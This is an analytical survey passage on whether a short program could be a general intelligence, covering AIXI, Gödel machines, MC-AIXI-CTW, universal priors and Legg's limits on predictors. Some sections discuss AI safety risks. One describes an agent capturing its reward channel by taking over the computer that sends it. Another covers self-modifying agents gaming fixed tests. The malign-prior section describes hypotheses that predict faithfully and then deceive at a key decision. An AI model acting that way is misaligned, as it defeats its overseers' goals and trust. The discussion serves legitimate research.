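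The theorem compares estimates, which can be a bad guide to actual rewards. If one agent would earn 90 but can prove only 10, and another would earn 30 and can prove 25, AIXItl follows the second. Any agent can meet the proof requirement by always estimating zero, but AIXItl then ignores it as soon as another program proves anything higher. Hutter doubts that very capable programs could produce good actions without some justification, but accepts that the justification might not translate into a provable estimate in reasonable time. A program may also give honest estimates that have no proof, or only a very long one. Hutter's remark that AIXItl would outperform humans if any computer program can is therefore too strong, unless that program can also prove good estimates.

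Changing agents from one cycle to the next also causes a problem, because a program may have to carry on a plan that another program began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

### The Gödel machine and OOPS

Hutter's algorithms never change how they search for proofs. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including its proof searcher. *Gödel Machines* describes the starting code, which contains an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms about the hardware, the code itself and the goal. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to some new code now is worth more than continuing to search. As soon as it finds one, the machine switches.

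Before the machine rewrites itself, it must prove that switching now is better than the alternatives, including waiting for a better rewrite. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that every such switch is therefore the best choice overall, judged by the machine's axioms and goal. The machine can also reduce the huge constants in Hutter's method, but only where it can prove that a change would do so. If it finds no proof, it keeps its original solver. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans wouldn't find a useful one either. This is hard to accept, because engineers routinely improve programs using only tests.

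*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that modifies its own code and judges the changes by experiment instead of proof. Its score on a set of software-repair tasks rose from 20% to 50%, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). The agent relies on a large language model, so it isn't a short program. It also depends on a fixed outside test, and *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that agents can exhaust such a test or find ways to score well without doing the task. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offers a compromise, which is to accept a change only if it passes a statistical test. Under the paper's assumptions, this limits the probability of ever accepting a change that is no improvement.

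Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) is closer to Levin search. It solves a series of problems and reuses earlier solutions in later ones. According to *The New AI*, it aims to find a solution in no more than about t/P steps, where P is the solution's probability under the searcher's initial weights and t is the number of steps needed to run and test it. Suppose a solution takes 40 bits to write from scratch but only 10 bits if it can call an earlier program. P then rises from 2^(−40) to 2^(−10), and the search becomes about a billion times shorter.

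Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* uses the example of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks the shortest solution has 2^30 − 1 moves, over a billion, but a recursive program of a few lines generates the moves for any number of disks. A search through programs can find this program even though searching through lists of moves would be hopeless.

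### An approximation that runs

MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent of Veness and colleagues, avoids the factor 2^l by not searching all programs. It replaces both the planning and prediction halves of AIXI. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and takes more samples of the actions that look promising. For prediction, it uses context tree weighting, which predicts each bit from the bits just before it. This method averages over many rules about how much of the recent past matters, giving simpler rules more weight. It applies Solomonoff's idea to a small class of hypotheses whose structure lets a computer calculate the average exactly and quickly. In the experiments, the agent used between 32 and 96 bits of recent history.

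The researchers tested it on nine small problems, including mazes, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, and a choice between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. On eight of them it came close to the best possible performance. Reaching that level took from 2,500 cycles of experience for a maze to 5 million for a three-card poker game. Choosing an action took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds.

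Planning mattered most in a version of the tiger problem where the agent has to listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door. The agent earned 3.97 per cycle with tree search, but lost 0.97 per cycle with a simpler method that builds no tree.

The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could detect only its immediate surroundings and whatever was in its line of sight. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when doing so is advantageous.

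Veness has said that the same agent would not become generally intelligent on an enormous computer. More processor power would improve it, but it would never come anywhere near full Solomonoff induction, because its class of hypotheses is too narrow and it can exploit only very simple patterns in a reasonable amount of data. He agreed with a user who had found that it couldn't tell two faces apart in photographs. Solomonoff induction would eventually predict the digits of π almost perfectly, because a short program prints them, but a predictor that relies on the last 96 bits would do no better than guessing, however fast it ran.

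Newer versions are faster but still play small games. *Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) announced Infotheory, a package that lets users replace the context tree with other predictors, including a neural network. The March update, described in *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026), runs MC-AIXI-CTW 70 to 140 times faster than *pyaixi*, a Python version, and up to 3 times faster than a C++ version, with similar rewards. For comparison, a computer 140 times faster would allow AIXItl to raise its limit l by about 7 bits.

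The update also includes AIQI, a newer agent from Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. It doesn't model its environment or plan ahead. The pseudocode has 16 lines, though it doesn't specify the predictor. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, which AIXI can't guarantee for small margins. The proof requires that the predictor's hypotheses include the true one, and the general way to ensure this uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A computable approximation built on context trees doesn't need the oracle, and in Noah's tests it ran 5 to 10 times faster than MC-AIXI-CTW.

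## What a short universal agent leaves unspecified

AIXI and AIXItl are short partly because their definitions assume so much. They start with a prior over hypotheses, receive a reward from outside, do their computing where the environment can't affect it, and rely on whichever hypotheses have predicted best. If any of these needs a long specification, the one-page program is only part of a general intelligence.

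### The prior

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that every learner needs a prior. Suppose a function f takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers in the same range. A learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

Each of the 16 unseen inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions fit the data, or about 2.9 × 10^20. Choosing a value for f(0) leaves 15 inputs free, so each possible value of f(0) occurs in 19^15 of these functions. A learner that considers all of them equally likely must therefore give each value a probability of 1/19, just as it would have before seeing any data. In general, with n inputs, k outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit, and each possible value at an unseen input occurs in k^(n−m−1) of them. This is a simple form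 of the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that no way of learning beats chance on average over all possible functions.

As with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, an obvious rule and a contrived one fit the data equally well. The rule f(x) = x gives f(0) = 0, while taking the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 gives f(0) = 9.

Experience with earlier problems cannot supply the preference either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of problems, treating each complete function as one observation, and find that the functions seen so far do not favor any possible next function over another. Evolution has the same difficulty. In their toy model, each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function and dies if it gets the day's input wrong. After three days, all the survivors have the correct outputs for inputs 4, 8 and 11. If every function was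 equally common at the start, only one in 19 of them survives the fourth day.

Solomonoff's preference for short programs breaks the tie and takes little text to state, but it is a strong assumption about the world. Fewer than one in a million of the 19^16 candidates can have a program shorter than 48 bits, because there aren't enough programs that short. A short universal agent learns quickly only if its world is far more regular than most worlds it could have been in.

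Which programs are short depends on the reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving up on an absolute notion of simplicity. They measure program length on a computer that can look up everything the learner already has, which they call its information vantage point. One can specify *Hamlet* by its full text, a compressed file or a download command, but a reader who owns a copy needs only the title. Similarly, a hypothesis counts as short if a short program can build it from a store of existing data, q.

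They then prove a limit on how far any rival can outperform Solomonoff induction with access to q. The log loss of a predictor is −log₂ P, where P is the probability it gave to the data that actually occurred, and its regret is its log loss minus the rival's. If the rival's code takes ℓ bits, the reasoning behind Solomonoff's mistake bound limits the regret to ℓ bits. The new theorem tightens this to

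regret ≤ MI^q(p : x) + a constant,

where p is the rival's code, x is the data, and MI^q(p : x) is the information about x that p contains and q doesn't. A rival with a million random digits in its code is very long, but the digits say nothing about the data and don't raise the limit. The theorem holds for any data, even if an adversary picks them. Since no short program can create information about x, the only way to do much better is to know something about the data already.

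Under this answer, the length of an intelligent program depends on how much q contains. A q that holds a copy of the web is enormous. An agent with an empty q can be short, but it may do much worse at first than a specialist with the relevant facts built in. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that computation alone could recover some of what is missing. In principle, someone in 1960 with unlimited computing power might have found today's learning algorithms, but not new telescope readings or later political events. The agent would have to observe those, and it would make mistakes while it learned, but its program would not need to be longer.

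The theorem is about prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves with two constructions that the choice of reference machine can do far more damage when an agent also acts.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first m cycles and has two possible actions in each. On the reference machine that defines this prior, the first m bits of every program determine whether the agent's two actions are swapped in each cycle. Every combination of these bits has the same weight. Each program that rewards an action is therefore matched by an equally weighted program that rewards the other action, so AIXI's expected reward is the same however it behaves. This machine is clearly contrived, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

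The "dogmatic prior" is harder to dismiss. It takes any computable way of behaving, π, such as always pulling the left lever, and adds a hypothesis that the world is exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect, except that the first departure from π leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI follows π, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture, so no evidence can count against it. Suppose the machine gives it 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, and that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. AIXI then values departing from π at no more than 1/101, or about 0.0099. If it values π at 0.02, it sticks to π, even if the other lever would have earned 1.

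A change of about 7 bits is enough to cause this, because programs for the ordinary machine need only about that many extra bits on the dogmatic one. For a pure predictor, the invariance theorem makes such a change harmless: it allows about seven more mistakes. For an agent, it can mean never trying anything new. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task that pays for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets only every third bit right, a dogmatic AIXI also gets a third of them right and does worse than a coin. (An AIXI that cares only about the next reward escapes, since no threat about the future affects it.)

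Some versions of AIXI therefore score close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure, and on a suitably chosen machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also show that Pareto optimality, one of the formal results in AIXI's favour, does not distinguish it from other agents, because every agent is Pareto optimal. For any two agents that ever act differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice forever and punishes the second's.

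One reply is to rule out unnatural machines. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone then has to choose the standard. An earlier attempt to define natural machines by how easily they simulate each other failed because the probabilities it needed don't exist. Another reply is to make the agent explore more, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the machine. But the agent must then take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous, and it can also meet the guarantee by entering a trap where its actions no longer make any difference.

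The case for a short program needs only one good short program. A dogmatic machine has to contain a description of the policy π, and a 210-bit interpreter has no room for an elaborate policy, although it might have room for "always pull left". This is some reason to expect a very simple machine to be free of dogmas, but it isn't proof. If the agent and the Legg–Hutter measure use the same machine, the problem doesn't arise on that measure, because AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. But nobody has shown that AIXI on any particular simple machine would do well by the human meaning of intelligence.

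### The goal

AIXI maximises its reward, a number that arrives with each observation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the reward function as part of the environment in *From AGI to ASI*. The agent's program doesn't have to specify a goal, so its length doesn't include the code that would describe one.

One could build in a goal by replacing the sum of rewards in the earlier listing with a function `goal(acts, percs)` that scores the whole history. The program then grows by roughly the length of that function. Some goals need little code. For an agent that observes a chessboard directly, "win at chess" needs the rules, which take a few dozen lines, or something like 1,000 to 2,000 bits in a dense encoding. The smallest change is to replace each reward r with 1 − r. Leike and Hutter note that this turns AIXI into an agent with the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score.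 The agent still predicts and plans as well as before, so the bits that specify a goal are largely separate from the bits that make an agent competent.

Goals about the outside world take many more bits to specify. If the agent sees through a camera, a function that rewards curing a disease has to recognise patients and recovery in streams of pixels, under every condition a very capable agent might bring about. There is no accepted estimate of how many bits this would take, or how many it would take to specify what people value in general.

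As with *Hamlet*, the length of a goal's description depends on what is already available. "Do what your users want" has 23 characters, fewer than 200 bits, and might be enough for an agent that already understood people and could connect the sentence to what it knew. A newly started AIXI has no such knowledge. Its programmers would also have to write, in advance, a rule for finding the concept of a user in hypotheses whose form they can't foresee.

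A reward channel avoids these additions to the code counted by k(x, y), because a supervisor supplies the rewards after the program starts. The program still needs information about the goal. A reward that is either 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so if specifying the goal takes 10,000 bits and rewards are the only evidence of it, the supervisor must give at least 10,000 rewards.

A supervisor's rewards fit the goal "do what the supervisor hopes for", but they equally fit "make the reward signal high". In *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen says that how natural each reading is is an important question. The two goals lead to different actions once the agent can raise the signal without pleasing the supervisor, for instance by taking over the computer that sends it. AIXI's equation adds up the numbers received, so by that definition taking over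 the computer is a good plan if it works. A reward channel therefore gives a short program a goal, but giving it the intended goal also requires a channel that the agent can't capture.

An agent that skilfully pursues an unwanted goal is still a general intelligence, but the missing bits matter to anyone who hopes to use it.

### The agent's place in the world

In AIXI's equation, the agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards, and nothing else passes between them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world it is trying to predict, so that world can damage the computer, copy it or rewrite its program.

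*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems an agent faces when it is part of its environment. Such an agent can't model the environment in full detail, because the model has to fit inside that environment. It also has to reason about itself as a physical object, with parts that can change or work against each other. AIXI's equation addresses neither problem. Each "max" for a future cycle assumes that the agent will still be there, choosing in the same way. AIXI could learn from experience that minor damage to its hardware lowers its rewards, but it couldn't learn about fatal damage this way because it wouldn't survive it.

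The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations as one sequence produced by one set of rules. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and find that it can fail in a surprisingly easy environment, where the reward always copies the action just taken. For some action sequences, the predictor never settles on this rule. These sequences are uncomputable and chosen by an adversary, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, as Solomonoff did, lets the predictor learn every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions.

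A more thorough repair uses a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will output, even programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering some borderline questions at random. If AIXI's hypotheses can use this oracle, they can include agents like AIXI itself, which the original version's hypotheses can't. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach underrated, because one such oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate the agent. They think its main weakness is that it assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how the agent would reason about improving itself. They are more doubtful about a proposal by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is just some of the bits in the environment's memory, because although it captures the whole problem, it assumes too little to imply much about intelligence.

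*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on reflective oracles. Its agent's hypotheses are whole universes, each containing the agent, and it predicts its own actions as well as what it will observe. The agent gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the similar agents share much of their code. The agent therefore starts out expecting other agents to resemble it.

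Being embedded in its universe changes how an agent acts. Suppose two identical agents must each cooperate or defect, without communicating. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other agent does, so under standard game theory each agent should defect. The embedded agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, their predictions of each other become consistent, and their behaviour approaches a new kind of equilibrium that takes similarities between agents into account.

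The repairs show that a universal agent can take its own existence into account, but no one has counted how many bits they add. How much the objection matters depends on the amount of computation. With unlimited computation, it is hard to avoid separating AIXI from its environment, because no computable universe could contain the machine that runs it. But a finite program such as AIXItl could run inside a large enough world, where the assumption that it is separate would be false, and for a program on a physical computer the assumption is also dangerous.

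### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

Solomonoff induction keeps any program that has predicted correctly, whatever the program does internally. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that some of these programs contain reasoners with aims of their own. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

A very short program can simulate a universe, like the 400-bit one that Yudkowsky imagined. Intelligent beings may evolve in it and work out that learners elsewhere use Solomonoff's prior. They may realise that some short programs simulate their universe and output part of it as a prediction. If they control that part, they control what those programs predict. They could simulate a learner's world and supply correct predictions for a long time, so that the learner's data would not rule those programs out. Then, at an important decision, they could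 supply a prediction that serves their own ends.

A program that goes through another universe might take fewer bits than a direct one, odd as that seems. Xu compares this to a version of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every character of code ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost anything in that language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and tell the computer to run it.

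To predict what a person will type, a direct program needs the laws of our universe, its starting state and a way to locate that person, which may take most of the bits. Xu estimates that the rival universe can be specified in far fewer bytes. Programs for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, take between 6 and 96 bytes depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for the place to read from to the shortest of these, which gives about 16 bytes, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000. The observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. The beings in the rival universe would also aim only at learners worth influencing. If one universe in a million to a billion uses a suitable reference machine, and one decision in a thousand is important, this shortens their program by 30 to 40 bits.

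These numbers are mostly guesses. The length of a Game of Life program is known, but the 8-byte figure depends on intelligence evolving from some pattern on an 8-by-8 square. Xu's evidence is that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever, but a pattern can do that without anything evolving.

Critics also object to the mechanism because the beings can't see the output of the program that simulates them. For every program that reads a cell as 1, an equally short one reads it as 0, so the beings may not know how to send a particular message. Xu replies that they could work out which ways of reading their universe are simplest and concentrate on those. The simplest ones may start at the first moment, long before any life exists, but a large starting time takes few bits to specify, and direct programs have to specify one too. Simulating other worlds would use a lot of the beings' resources, and different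 civilisations might push in opposite directions and cancel each other out. However, the treachery adds no bits to the program, because it follows from the beings' own reasoning and nobody has to write it in.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why Cole Wyeth, once sceptical of the argument that the Solomonoff prior is malign, came to accept part of it. Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses to make predictions, has no built-in expectation that its data come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine rather than, say, from the inside of a star. A hypothesis that describes our world directly needs extra bits to specify this, whereas beings in another universe who want to influence decisions would simulate only decision-makers. But Wyeth lists many conditions the argument needs, including that the other universe be simple, produce intelligence fairly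 early, have computing power to spare, and contain beings who care a great deal about other universes. The hypothesis that such beings are producing the data also loses weight over time if the interference it predicts never comes. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

Another objection, raised by the blogger nostalgebraist in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the beings have to understand a predictor more powerful than anything they could run. The argument therefore works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. A reply in the same discussion is that such gaps in required computing power are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ hugely in efficiency.

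Limits on running time weaken the argument but do not remove it. With unlimited computation, the hypotheses include every simulated universe. With a finite limit, a program that simulates a universe for billions of years counts only if the limit is large enough, and on a physical computer it would never finish. Commenters on Wyeth's post discuss a predictor that runs all programs up to a certain length for a certain time. One notes that the time limit would usually exclude our own universe as well. The search might then settle on a short, efficient learning program, which could have goals of its own. Another replies that such a predictor still has a bound on its total error, much like Solomonoff's. But a program that predicts well for years and then gives its user one misleading prediction at a critical decision stays well within such a bound.

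## Legg's proof that powerful predictors must be long

Solomonoff induction takes little text to define, but no computer can carry it out. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no method a computer can carry out is both as short and as general. A program that learns to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex. The proof holds even if the program has unlimited time, memory and data, so it seems to contradict the claim that enough computing power would make a very short general intelligence possible. Legg extended the conclusion to agents, because an agent that maximises its reward has to predict which actions will bring reward.

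### What counts as learning a sequence

In this proof, a predictor is a program that reads the first bits of a sequence and always outputs a guess at the next one. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on. It may make any finite number of mistakes first, and nobody has to know when it has made the last one. The proof covers only computable sequences, meaning those that some program prints.

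By this standard, a short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns a sequence of a billion random bits followed by endless zeros. It gets about half of the first billion guesses wrong and none after that. A slightly longer program can learn every sequence that repeats a block of bits, however long and random the block. These examples alone don't settle whether a cleverer program of similar length could learn every sequence.

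### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

To defeat a predictor, print the opposite of each of its guesses:

```
x = []
while True:
    bit = 1 - predict(x)
    print(bit)
    x.append(bit)
```

Suppose `predict` guesses the more common bit so far, or 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the program prints 1. Now 1 is more common, so the next guess is 1 and the program prints 0. That makes a tie, so the next guess is 0 and the program prints 1. The predictor gets every bit wrong, even though the resulting sequence, 101010…, is very simple.

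The program consists of the predictor and a few extra lines. Let K(p) be the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as the predictor p, and let c be the length of the extra lines, which is under 200 bits at the density of Tromp's code. The defeating sequence ω then satisfies

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. It doesn't learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n, and therefore

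K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that learns every sequence of up to 10,000 bits must itself be at least about 9,800 bits long. Guessing at random doesn't avoid this limit, because if the predictor outputs probabilities, the defeating program can estimate them and print the less likely bit each time. The predictor then does no better than guessing by coin flip.

### The shortest predictor that works

Legg also showed that the limit is nearly exact, since a predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and uses one whose output matches the data so far. The difficulty, as with Solomonoff induction, is that some programs stop producing output but keep running, and a predictor that waits for one might never make its next prediction.

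Legg's solution is to build in a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on printing forever. After k bits of data, the predictor does the following:

1. Run all the programs until h of them have each printed k + 1 bits.
2. Discard any of these whose first k bits disagree with the data.
3. Of those left, take the program that comes first in a fixed order, and output its next bit. If none are left, output 0.

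Step 1 always finishes, because h programs are certain to print k + 1 bits. Early on, the first h to do so may include a program that later stops printing, and this can cause a mistake. But there are only finitely many such programs, and for large enough k none of them ever prints k + 1 bits. From then on, the h programs are exactly the ones that never stop printing, and the data eventually rule out all those that print a sequence other than the one being predicted.

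Since h is less than 2^(n+1), writing it down takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, including a marker for where the number ends. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits. The rest of the predictor has a fixed length, so for large n, h makes up nearly all of the predictor's text.

Unfortunately, no program can calculate h for every n. The predictor exists, but there is no general method for writing it down.

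### Why mathematics can't identify these predictors

Legg also proved a result in the style of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof in a given formal system (a set of axioms and rules of inference). Legg showed that for any such system there is a number m such that, if n is greater than m, the system can't prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though infinitely many programs do.

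Legg imagines a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor has this ability, and then prints that predictor. The program contains the axioms, a proof checker and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log₂ n bits, and its output can't be much more complex than that. But a predictor with the ability has a complexity of at least n − c, which is larger once n is large enough. So if everything the formal system proves is true, the search never finds a proof. Legg estimates that m is about 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

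Legg concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become experimental. This is a less serious problem for the claim about short programs, which requires only that a program work, even if nobody can prove that it learns every sequence up to some level. AIXItl does depend on proofs, but they show only that a program's estimate of its own performance isn't too high.

### Replacing the missing number with a time limit

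The same paper contains a result that removes most of the conflict. Legg proved that a single predictor of fixed length learns every sequence for which some program prints the n-th bit within 2^n steps. He noted that a faster-growing limit, such as 2^(2^n), would work as well. Hibbard (2008), in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, restated the result for any computable time limit T(n) that grows with n. The predictor can look like this:

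```
def predict(x):
    n = len(x)
    for p in first_programs(n):
        out = run(p, T(n + 1))
        if len(out) > n and out[:n] == x:
            return out[n]
    return 0
```

Here `run` returns whatever p prints within the given number of steps. The predictor follows the first program on the list that the data have not yet ruled out. A program that stops printing delays the predictor only until the time limit, so the predictor no longer needs h.

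Suppose that some program q, the j-th on the list, prints the sequence within the time limit, at least from some point on. Once there are at least j bits of data and q runs within the limit, q passes the test every time. Only the j − 1 programs ahead of it can still cause mistakes, and each can cause at most one more, because a program that has printed a wrong bit disagrees with the data from then on. After at most j − 1 further mistakes, every guess is correct. The length of this predictor is K(T) plus a constant, where K(T) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the time limit.

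The method is essentially one that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. The textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* describes it in terms of a scientist who has a fixed list of hypotheses and always conjectures the first one consistent with the data. Gold's method requires every hypothesis on the list to always give an answer, and the list of all programs meets this requirement if each program has a time limit.

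*Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) gives a theorem by Barzdin and Freivalds which, together with a related result, implies that a single predictor can learn every sequence in a set exactly when one computable time limit covers the set. The argument above shows that such a time limit yields a predictor. Conversely, once a predictor p has learned a sequence, it can generate the rest by treating its own guesses as the next bits. The time p takes therefore gives a limit T that covers everything p can learn, and a program of at most K(p) bits plus a constant can calculate T. So if the only requirement is to learn eventually, a longer program's only advantage over a shorter one is that it can specify a faster-growing time limit.

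### How few bits an enormous time limit takes

A fast-growing limit needs very little text. The Ackermann function is a standard example:

```
def A(m, n):
    if m == 0: return n + 1
    if n == 0: return A(m - 1, 1)
    return A(m - 1, A(m, n - 1))
```

A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. If T(n) = A(n, n), the limit eventually exceeds 2^n, 2^(2^n) and every other "primitive recursive" function. Roughly, a function is primitive recursive if a program can calculate it while fixing the number of repetitions of each loop before that loop starts.

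An odd consequence is that a program of less than a page can get an infinite score on an intelligence measure that Hibbard proposed in 2011. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) describes the measure as a contest between a predictor and an "evader", a program that takes the predictor's past guesses as input and aims to make the next one wrong. Predictors rank higher if they can learn to predict evaders with longer running times. Level m covers evaders whose running time eventually stays below a limit built from the first m functions on a list of primitive recursive functions. Alexander and Hibbard show that, for each level, some predictor with a suitable time limit reaches it. Apart from a fixed amount of code, the predictor only has to specify m, so reaching level one million takes roughly 20 extra bits. If the time limit is A(n, n), the same proof covers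 all the levels together, which makes the score infinite.

The limit 2^n is more than enough for the physical world. Hibbard cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations so far, and 2^n passes that number at about n = 400. He therefore accepts the predictor with this limit as an elegant universal predictor for our universe, but one too slow to run in it. After 400 bits of data, the code above may need 400 × 2^401 steps, or about 2 × 10^123, to make its next guess. Legg's version, which tries every program of up to n bits, would need about 10^241 steps.

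### Chaitin's constant

A program can also contain a time limit that no short program could calculate. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) suggests storing digits of Chaitin's constant, Ω. This is the probability that a machine fed coin tosses in place of a program eventually stops, which is the same as the total weight 2^(−length) of all programs that stop. Consider an imaginary machine with only four programs:

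| Length | Weight | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | never stops |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | stops after 5 steps |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | stops after a million steps |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | never stops |

Here Ω is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, or 0.011 in binary. Someone who knows only the first two digits after the point, 01, can run all four programs until those that have stopped have a total weight of 1/4, which takes 5 steps. Someone who also knows the third digit waits for a total of 3/8, which takes a million steps. The predictor uses the waiting time as its time limit, so knowing the third digit raises the limit from 5 steps to a million.

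With b digits, the predictor misses the programs that stop only after the limit, and their total weight is below 2^(−b). (For data of a fixed length, every relevant program can stop once it has printed the data and one more bit.) The commenter argued that each extra digit halves, on average, the weight of the programs that the predictor handles badly. Wyeth replied that this applies to Solomonoff induction and not really to AIXItl, which searches for proofs, and the commenter agreed.

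The digits of Ω show how a short program can do well despite Legg's theorem. It takes about 1,000 digits to be sure of including every program of up to 1,000 bits, which matches the length of Legg's predictor, but 20 digits are enough to leave out less than a millionth of the total weight. Legg's theorem applies to predictors that succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity, while the Legg–Hutter measure is a weighted average in which a complex environment hardly counts. If the same reasoning applies to agents, then k(x, y) at enormous y has to grow only when x gets very close to the highest possible score, by about one bit each time the remaining gap halves.

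No general method can calculate the digits of Ω, so for most purposes this approach is no more practical than Legg's h. A computable limit such as A(n, n) avoids the problem, but it always leaves out some slower sequences.

### What happens to the defeating sequence

Legg's theorem applies to the time-limited predictor too, so some short program must defeat it. This program prints the opposite of each of the predictor's guesses. Its length is only K(T) plus a constant, but it has to run the predictor to print each bit, and the predictor runs other programs for up to T steps. The predictor fails to learn the resulting sequence only because no program prints it within the time limit. A larger T makes that sequence learnable, but the predictor with the larger T is defeated by a new sequence that takes even longer to compute.

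Legg also constructed single sequences that each defeat many predictors. For any n, the construction considers all the predictors shorter than n bits, finds the one that has made the fewest mistakes so far, and outputs the opposite of its guess. Each new bit adds a mistake to the current leader's total, so every one of these predictors makes infinitely many mistakes. The sequence has a complexity of only about n. But if n is large, the sequence must take an extreme amount of computation to produce, because otherwise the short predictor with the limit 2^n would learn it.

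Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, as long as changing a 0 to a 1 adds little complexity. One such measure adds a program's length in bits to the binary logarithm of the steps it takes per bit, so doubling the time counts the same as adding one bit of length. Under this measure, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n, but almost all of that can come from running time. For example, a short predictor can run each program of ℓ bits for 2^(n − ℓ) steps for every new bit of data, and base its guess on the first program that matches the data so far. Each guess then takes about 2^n steps.

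That option isn't available on a limited computer. Suppose a predictor may take at most t steps per guess. The program that defeats it takes only slightly more than t steps per bit. Learning every sequence that a program of up to n bits can print at, say, 2t steps per bit therefore requires a predictor of about n bits. Legg's theorem is a serious obstacle in this case, where the predictor has no more computing power than whatever it is trying to predict.

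Other intelligent agents may well be in that position. Hibbard proved that either side in the contest between predictor and evader can win if it has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents. He called the contest an arms race. He also tested small programs that used lookup tables to learn each other's behaviour, and gave the winner of each round a larger table. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the computing resources and kept them, but more frequent random choices could make the contest stable.

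### Learning eventually and learning quickly

All these results are about learning in the limit, which is a weak requirement. A predictor could be wrong for a trillion years and still count as having learned the sequence. The time-limited predictor above could be that slow. If the right program is 100 bits long, there may be about 10^30 programs ahead of it on the list, each of which can cause a mistake. The predictor also adds only one program to its list for each bit of data, so it may not reach the right one until it has seen about 10^30 bits.

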